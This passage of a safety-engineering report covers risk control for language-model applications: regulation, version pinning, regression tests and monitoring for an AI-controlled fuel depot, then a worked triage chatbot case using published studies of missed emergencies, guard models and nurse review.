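**Industrial control.** CISA gives the most direct guidance. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control systems, because they can be unreliable and invent information. It also advises limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and considering first whether an established technology would do the job. The depot's design fits this advice poorly, because the model sends commands and the operator reacts only to an alarm. Having the operator approve each delivery would fit better. The guidance is not law, but a depot that departed from it would need a good reason in its safety case.

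*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including the order of controls in Article 9(5). These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The regulation also moves machinery out of the main scheme, and the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery law by 2 August 2028.

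The new law's list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems includes one for generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models. The law also adds fines for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4), which require companies in the AI supply chain to give one another information and help. These fines could give a builder some leverage over a reluctant supplier.

A system can be dangerous without having a "safety function" in the legal sense. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, limit that term to systems whose providers intend them to prevent or reduce risks, and exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience. A hazard analysis considers what happens when the system fails, whatever its provider intended, so it would include the depot's tank overflowing even if the depot described its model as automation.

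**Medical devices.** The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products with their own EU safety laws, so the 2028 date applies to high-risk AI in them. Until then, much depends on whether a product counts as a medical device. None of the 27 AI scribes the NHS was using in August 2026 was regulated as a medical device. Utah handles AI prescribing through agreements with individual companies. Each agreement sets detailed conditions for one product, but none sets a general standard for generative AI.

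### Why approval expires

A safety case describes a system at one moment, but the system then changes in at least three ways. The supplier replaces the model. Users change their habits. Drivers who have come to trust a voice-controlled car, for example, may watch the road less, so the assumption that they miss only one failed stop command in 20 becomes too optimistic. Documents go out of date, for example when a depot starts to store a chemical that is missing from its list of safe combinations.

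Builders usually guard against unannounced changes by version pinning, which keeps the application on one named version of the model. They should also hold constant everything else that affects the output, including the instructions, the speech recognition software and the documents used for retrieval. The IET recommends this kind of control for data, operating systems, third-party code and AI tools as well as for a company's own software. Pinning works only until the supplier retires the old version, and it preserves that version's faults.

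Before moving to a new version, the team runs regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work. The Talk2Drive experiment shows why an average score is not enough. GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its average delay was longer, and a car at 100 km/h would travel about 35 metres further during that delay. When the driver said "The front vehicle is weird", GPT-3.5 Turbo changed lanes and GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed. Either response might be right, depending on the traffic, but a safety case written for one would not cover the other.

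Regression tests should therefore follow the hazard log:

1. For each hazard, collect the inputs that could lead to it. For a car that fails to stop, these include different ways of saying "stop", noisy recordings, empty transcripts and every phrase that has caused an incident.
2. Set the pass mark from the safety requirement, including the longest acceptable delay.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same inputs, several times each if their answers vary.
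4. Investigate every new failure that could kill or seriously injure someone, even if the total number of failures has dropped. An update that fixes 20 wrong lane changes and adds two refusals to stop may be more dangerous than the version it replaces.
5. Test the other layers again with the new model's errors. A guard that caught 90% of the old model's mistakes may share more blind spots with the new one.

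The team then updates the safety case, or keeps the old version if the new one fails.

Under European law, high-risk systems that are on the market before the new duties begin are exempt from them until their design changes significantly. Replacing the language model at the centre of a product could well count as such a change, and complying with the new duties would make the update expensive. A company might then put off moving to a safer model, and leave a known fault in place, to keep its exemption.

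### Monitoring, incidents and withdrawal

Tests before an update cannot show how conditions will change afterwards, so the team also has to monitor the system in use. The most useful figure is often the number of times each layer has had to act. The depot's case assumes one dangerous command a year, so the interlock should shut the valve about once a year. If that assumption is right and the events are independent, the chance of four or more activations in a year is only about 2%, so four activations are a strong sign that something has changed. But if the true rate rose to five a year, there would still be a 27% chance of fewer than four activations in a year.

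A year without activations would be weak evidence of safety, because 37% of years would have none even at the assumed rate, and a broken interlock would also record none. The depot can learn faster from more frequent events, such as deliveries that come within 5% of the tank's limit or commands that the operator corrects. CISA advises operators to log the AI's inputs and outputs, and to record its actions under a separate identity so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's.

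A log prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Staff should report near misses as well as injuries. Each report should include the model's version, the input, the output and any layer that stopped the error. The depot should send relevant reports to the supplier, which can warn other customers. If a fault appears once a year at each of 50 depots, a single depot would take years to understand it, but the supplier could see a pattern within weeks. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

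The team should decide when to withdraw the model before anyone depends on it, because managers will find it harder to switch off a system that is saving money. CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. The depot's could be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The depot sends more than 1,000 commands in a year | Recalculate the risk before sending more |
| The supplier announces that it will retire the pinned version | Test the replacement, and fill by hand if the tests are not finished in time |
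| The interlock acts four times in 12 months | Fill by hand until the team finds the cause |
| A dangerous command gets past the interlock | Stop deliveries at once, repair the interlock and reopen the hazard analysis |
| The supplier reports a fault that could cause overfilling | Fill by hand until tests show that the layers stop it |

Each response needs a named person with the authority to carry it out. The depot also has to keep manual filling as a realistic option. Operators who have not filled by hand for a year may make more mistakes than the model they are replacing, so they should practise on ordinary working days.

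## A worked strategy for a medical triage assistant

An imaginary chat assistant can show how the four steps of risk control fit together. A group of English general practices offers it on their website. It runs on a rented language model, asks patients about their symptoms and tells them whether to seek emergency care, see a doctor or stay at home. Its description of use is as follows:

- Users: adults registered with the practices who can write in English. Worried relatives, people with little English and people in great distress will use it too.
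- Hours: 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day, while nurses are on duty. At other times the page shows only telephone numbers.
- Links to services: the assistant can transfer a chat to a nurse, book an appointment and display the emergency number. It cannot call an ambulance or read medical records.
- Volume: 100,000 conversations a year, 2,000 of them with patients who need emergency care. Both numbers are assumed.

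One drawback of the limited hours is that patients who find the assistant closed may ask a public chatbot instead. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms increased in the evening and at night. But a night service without nurses would be more dangerous, because several of the controls below need a nurse.

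The guidewords from "Identifying the hazards of one application" give these deviations for four hazards:

| Hazard | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| A patient with an emergency stays at home | Other than: the assistant recommends an appointment instead of emergency care | The model sticks to its first impression |
| | Omission: the assistant does not ask about the deciding symptom | The model answers before it has enough information |
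| | Omission: the patient does not act on correct advice | The warning comes at the end of a long answer |
| A person at risk of suicide does not reach a human | Omission: the assistant does not transfer the chat | The person only hints at the risk, or denies it |
| | Other than: the assistant shows a telephone number instead | The designers provided only a standard message |
| A patient follows dangerous advice on self-treatment | Too much: the advised dose is too high | The model confuses two strengths of tablet |
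| | Commission: the assistant suggests a medicine that reacts with another | The assistant cannot see the patient's prescriptions |
| Help arrives too late | Late: a reply takes minutes | The servers are overloaded |
| | Commission: the assistant sends people with minor illnesses to hospital, where they delay others | The model is too cautious |

### How often chatbots miss emergencies

The best-known test is of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant. In January 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Some cases described worsening asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health did not send the patient to the emergency department in 33 of 64 answers about these two conditions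 (52%), and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. But it recognised the emergency in all 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a torn aorta.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British news site for health professionals, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined this objection by giving one version of each case to six general-purpose models in several formats. These are the results for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases:

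| Patient's message | Model's answer | Urgency rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original structured form | One letter from A to D, with an explanation | 17% |
| Everyday language | Free text | 50% |
| Everyday language | One letter only | 21% |

Every free-text "miss" was advice to be seen the same day, which the graders scored as care within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to hospital at once. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. It comes from two conditions and depends heavily on the form of the answer.

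However, about 60% of all free-text answers made emergency care conditional on something the patient had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. This is reasonable if the conversation continues, but a patient who closes the chat has to work out alone whether they need emergency care.

Hua and colleagues tested the timing of advice by revealing each patient's information in stages. They gave 11 models a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, and scored them on 269 stages, 51 of which called for urgent care. GPT-5.5 missed the need for urgent care at five of those 51 stages (9.8%), the fewest of any model, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, missed it most often (56.9%). Because there were only 51 urgent stages, GPT-5.5's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 21%. It also recommended urgent care at 16.5% of the stages that didn't need it.

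The most common fault was answering too soon. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so only 33.5% of the time. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports a related fault in simulated emergency departments, where the models' triage did not improve with what patients said after their first complaint.

These tests use scripted patient messages, whereas real patients decide for themselves what to say. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess, randomly assigning them to use one of three language models or any other source they liked. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5%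 of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than people using other sources.

Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are all now old, but a better model would not solve every problem they found. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added any symptoms. The models also responded inconsistently. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

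### How chatbots handle a mental health crisis

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested each chatbot on 112 invented cases. Every message contained all the facts needed to judge the urgency. The chatbots underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often identified the person's severe deterioration but cited the absence of active suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. They reported high confidence in all 23 wrong answers.

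Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The chatbots correctly judged only 19.6% of the cases that needed care within a week. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review updated in 2026, likewise found that chatbots agreed with experts at the extremes of suicide risk but could not distinguish the levels in between.

Software can recognise a crisis without responding to it. Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded when ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis banner. In a scenario where a person had identified a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 versions that left out test results and in none of the 16 that included them. Across three scenarios of this kind, it appeared in 16 of 96 conversations, compared with 23 of 96 when the person had not identified a method. The written advice was more reliable. In the psychiatric cases with one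 correct answer, it understated the urgency only once in 64.

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, another review, found that there is no agreed standard for identifying a crisis and that some chatbots only pointed users to outside resources. The general practices therefore have to set their own requirement, which is that a nurse joins the chat within two minutes (assumed).

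### Narrowing the task and fixing the rules

None of these evaluations measured how often chatbots give patients dangerous advice on self-treatment, but the practices can avoid most of that hazard without knowing the rate. The first option in "The order in which controls are preferred" is to remove the hazard or narrow the task, so the assistant will never write advice about medicines. When a patient can stay at home, software shows a leaflet that clinicians have approved. If the leaflet names a drug, the software first shows a fixed question about other medicines and allergies. The model cannot invent a dose under this design, though it can still select the wrong leaflet.

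The practices also exclude pregnancy and mental health, and send patients with either straight to a nurse, but this will not catch everyone. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with the same exclusions. It tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that takes a patient's history before a clinic visit. Two of the 114 patients who started a chat had an excluded problem that was missed beforehand because the clinic had recorded a different reason for their visit. Similarly, someone at risk of suicide may begin by asking about poor sleep.

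The next control is a fixed form about red-flag symptoms, which are signs of a possible emergency. Before the chat starts, every patient answers yes-or-no questions about chest pain, difficulty breathing, weakness on one side, heavy bleeding and similar symptoms. Any "yes" brings up a fixed instruction to call the emergency number, and the model cannot override it. The number is also fixed, because Bean and colleagues saw a model recommend calling part of an American telephone number and then the Australian emergency number.

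A general list of red flags mostly covers emergencies that chatbots already recognise, such as strokes. It protects much less against the asthma and ketoacidosis cases that ChatGPT Health missed, which had milder symptoms. One asthma patient could still speak in full sentences, which ChatGPT Health treated as reassuring. The form therefore needs extra questions for people with certain conditions, such as whether an inhaler has fully relieved their wheezing, and clinicians have to decide which answers require emergency care.

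Asking for measurements may also help. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the ChatGPT Health cases on OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians. According to Weilnhammer and colleagues, OpenEvidence underestimated 25% of emergencies when given only symptoms and none when also given measurements. But ChatGPT Health did no better with measurements, so the practices should test whether they help their own model.

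### A lookup of trigger words

Safety engineers at York have proposed a simple control for such conversations, in which software searches each message for trigger words and passes the patient to a human when it finds one. The practices could list words and phrases about suicide and self-harm. Engineers can check such a lookup completely. It would also avoid the fault that Ramaswamy and colleagues found in the crisis banner, because it detects a listed phrase whether or not the message also contains blood test results.

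The lookup cannot recognise a risk that the patient expresses in other words. It would miss:

- Paraphrase: "Everyone will be better off when I'm gone" contains no obvious trigger word.
- Other languages: a patient may switch to Polish or Urdu when upset, and an English list will not match. Misspellings cause the same problem.
- Denial: a person who answers "no" to a direct question, and avoids the subject afterwards, gives the software nothing to find.

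It would also react to harmless messages, such as "this cough is killing me" or "my father died by suicide and I've had headaches since the funeral". Adding phrases catches more people at risk but raises more false alarms. Suppose that 500 of the 100,000 conversations involve someone at risk of suicide, and that one nurse takes all the transferred chats, at ten minutes each. All the numbers in this table are assumed or follow from assumptions:

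| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk found | 60% (300) | 80% (400) |
| Other conversations flagged | 3% (2,985) | 15% (14,925) |
| Transfers a day | 9 | 42 |
| Transfers that involve someone at risk | 1 in 11 | 1 in 38 |
| Chance that the nurse is already busy | 11% | 50% |

The long list finds 100 more people a year, but half of all transfers wait, including those of people at risk. A second nurse would shorten the wait. With either list, the lookup misses far more than the 10% that the lowest safety integrity level allows, so it cannot be the only control.

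A permanent "talk to a nurse" button would help people who want to speak to someone, whatever words they use. A guard model can look for paraphrases and read other languages. It also has different weaknesses from the lookup, so combining them is better than using two guard models. Neither works reliably against denial, so the remaining protection is a nurse who notices that something is wrong while talking to the patient about another problem.

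### The model, the guard and the nurse

The practices next consider changes to the model. They rent it, so they can restrict its output and write instructions but cannot retrain it. They limit it to four conclusions: emergency care, a doctor within a stated time, staying home, or "ask another question". The last option, like "request unclear" in the voice-controlled car, is for cases where the model has too little information.

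Instructions need testing on each hazard separately, because a team that looks only at the overall score could adopt a more dangerous version. In the study by Hua and colleagues, the short instruction raised the overall score of Gemini Flash Lite, a small Google model, from 44.7 to 56.8, but the number of urgent cases the model missed also rose, from three to ten out of 51.

Adjusting the thresholds is another option. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots ranked cases by urgency fairly well but set the thresholds between levels differently. The researchers worked out a correction for each chatbot and applied it to new descriptions of the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before. Nobody has yet shown that the correction works on new cases.

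A guard model then reads the whole conversation and looks only for signs of an emergency. It may raise the urgency but never lower it. The guard should not rely on the first model's stated confidence, because the chatbots' confidence was high in every missed emergency that Weilnhammer and colleagues observed.

The last layer is a nurse, who can read the transcript or phone the patient. The nurse has to check everyone the assistant does not send to emergency care, not just those told to stay at home, because when chatbots missed an emergency in the tests, they usually told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two. The nurse should form an opinion before seeing the assistant's.

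England's telephone service, NHS 111, gives an idea of how well such a nurse might do. In *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) studied 98,946 calls in which a call handler without clinical training assessed the patient and a clinician, usually a nurse, then reassessed them. Of the 3,003 patients whom emergency departments later rated as needing immediate or very urgent care, the clinicians had judged that 493 (16%) could wait more than six hours. Clinicians differed widely, so the practices would have to measure their own nurses' performance.

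Following the method in "Allocating layers of protection", the practices set failures against layers. The trigger-word lookup and the button share a column because both lead to a nurse:

| Failure | Narrower task | Red-flag form | Lookup and button | Guard model | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model underestimates a fully described emergency | No effect | Works if a question covers it | No effect | May catch it | May catch it |
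| The patient leaves out the deciding symptom | No effect | Works if a question covers it | No effect | Fails: same text | Only by phoning |
| A person at risk of suicide hints at it | Works if the person first names a mental health problem | No effect | Lookup fails, button may help | May catch it | May catch it |
| A person at risk of suicide denies it | No effect | No effect | Fails | Probably fails | Only by phoning, and not reliably |
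| The model gives a dangerous dose | Prevents it: fixed leaflets | No effect | No effect | Not needed | Not needed |
| The servers stop responding | No effect | Works if it runs separately | Button works if it runs separately | Fails | Only if an alarm tells the nurse |

The last row calls for one more control. If no reply arrives within 20 seconds (assumed), the patient's own browser should display the telephone numbers. In the AMIE trial, replies became so slow after 50 conversations that the researchers switched to a smaller model. The practices could not switch models without repeating their tests.

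### The residual risk of a missed emergency

The practices decide that missed emergencies may cause at most one death or serious injury a year. This target is assumed, as are most of the inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies a year | 2,000 | Assumed |
| Share the model underestimates | 10% | Assumed, close to GPT-5.5's 9.8% with the short instruction in Hua and colleagues' test |
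| Share of those that the red-flag form misses | 50% | Assumed |
| Share of the rest that the guard model misses | 20% | Assumed |
| Share of the rest that the nurse misses | 20% | Assumed, rounded up from Sexton and colleagues' 16% |
| Missed emergencies that kill or seriously injure | 10% | Assumed |

The target therefore allows ten missed emergencies a year, but the model alone would miss 200. If the layers fail independently, four emergencies a year would get past all of them (200 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2), which is well within the target.

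But the model, the guard and a nurse who reads the transcript all depend on what the patient typed. Suppose the patient never mentioned the deciding symptom in 30% of the emergencies that the model missed. This share is assumed. It matches the nine of Bean and colleagues' 30 conversations in which the user began with partial information and never added any symptoms, but it could be higher among missed emergencies. The calculation then has two parts:

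1. In 140 cases, the text contains the deciding symptom and the layers work as before. They miss 140 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about three.
2. In 60 cases, the text does not contain it. The red-flag form still catches half because it asks directly. The guard and the nurse catch none of the other 30.

The total is about 33 missed emergencies a year, eight times the first estimate and more than three times the target. By phoning the patient and asking questions, the nurse can catch 80% of those 30, which lowers the total to about nine.

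| What the nurse does | Missed emergencies if failures are independent | Missed emergencies if 30% of the model's misses lack the deciding symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the transcript | 4 | 33 |
| Phones the patient | 4 | 9 |

Reading the transcript is enough to meet the target only if missing information causes no more than about 6% of misses. A guard that missed 2% instead of 20% would reduce the 33 missed emergencies only to 30, but if better questions on the form meant that it missed a quarter of the cases instead of half, the total would fall to about 16.

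Even the nine is uncertain, and it is close to the limit. If the model missed 12% of emergencies instead of 10%, the total would be almost 11. The calculation also leaves out patients who ignore correct advice, a problem that every triage service has.

### Comparison with the existing service

The assistant should not have to be perfect if the service it replaces is imperfect. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* reports that, during the first wave, NHS 111 advised self-care or a non-urgent assessment for 26% of the callers who later died or needed organ support. Of everyone who received that advice, 1.3% had one of those outcomes. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* reports the same outcomes for 3.5% of callers to whom Yorkshire's ambulance service did not send an emergency response.

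The existing service also raises many false alarms. In the Yorkshire study, a third of callers received an ambulance but neither went to hospital nor deteriorated. Sexton and colleagues found that, among patients rated as needing care within two hours, only 21% of those rated by call handlers went to an emergency department in the next day, compared with 46% of those rated by clinicians.

At first sight the assistant looks far safer. With a nurse who phones, it would miss nine of 2,000 emergencies, or less than 0.5%, whereas the NHS 111 clinicians underestimated 16%. This comparison is unfair to the clinicians for three reasons:

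- The 16% comes from real patients, some of whom may have got worse after the call. The assistant's figure rests on written cases and assumptions.
- NHS 111 sends many of the clearest emergencies straight to emergency care, so the clinicians see the harder ones.
- The two figures use different definitions. Sexton and colleagues relied on ratings made at the hospital, while the authors of written cases decide in advance what counts as an emergency.

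The effect on patients also depends on what they would have done without the assistant. Even an imperfect assistant may help someone who would have ignored their symptoms, but someone who would have called an ambulance would be worse off if it wrongly reassured them. The practices need to run the assistant and the existing service on the same patients to find out which is safer.

### Four possible decisions

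| Decision | When it would be justified |
|---|---|
| Deploy, with nurses reading transcripts | Tests on real patients show that missing information causes no more than about 6% of the model's misses |
| Restrict: the assistant identifies emergencies and takes a history, and a nurse phones everyone else | The nurses can phone quickly enough, and the estimate of nine missed emergencies holds up |
| Trial under supervision | The restricted version might meet the target, but the estimate depends on assumptions that a trial can test |
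| Do not use | No nurse is available, or the assistant misses more emergencies than the existing service on the same patients |

On these numbers, the practices should try the restricted version under supervision. They cannot justify deployment with transcripts alone, because the estimate is more than three times the target. They should not yet adopt the restricted version permanently, because it needs many nurses. Assuming the assistant sends 10% of patients to emergency care and a nurse spends ten minutes calling each of the others, at least three nurses would be on the phone throughout opening hours. The assistant would be worth having only if it saved them enough time on each call.

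The AMIE trial shows how to supervise such a test. A physician watched every chat live and had instructions to stop it if the patient might harm someone, became distressed by the AI, faced possible clinical harm or asked to end the session. After ten patients, the researchers paused to review all the data before continuing. No physician had to stop any of the 100 completed chats, but three times the physician corrected or clarified something with the patient.

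By the 3/*n* rule from "How much risk reduction is needed and what tests can show", 100 chats without a stop are compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%. The chats provide almost no evidence about missed emergencies, because clinic staff had already screened out patients with emergencies. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians completed after a visit in the trial, they reported having had no chance to read the chat or its summary beforehand. A nurse who phones without reading the history may have to ask for it again.

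The practices' own trial would need to be much larger. To show that the whole system misses no more than ten in 2,000 emergencies, they would need to observe about 600 emergencies without a miss, which means 30,000 conversations at the assumed rate. In each conversation, the assistant would record its advice, and the nurse would phone the patient and decide without seeing it. The practices would later check hospital records to find out which patients had needed emergency care, as Sexton and colleagues did.

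The trial would also test the most important assumption. If the model missed 10% of 600 emergencies, the practices could examine those 60 misses and count how many patients had left out the deciding symptom. If 18 had, the 95% confidence interval for their share of the misses would be about 18% to 42%. Even the lower end is three times the 6% limit, so the nurses would have to keep phoning.
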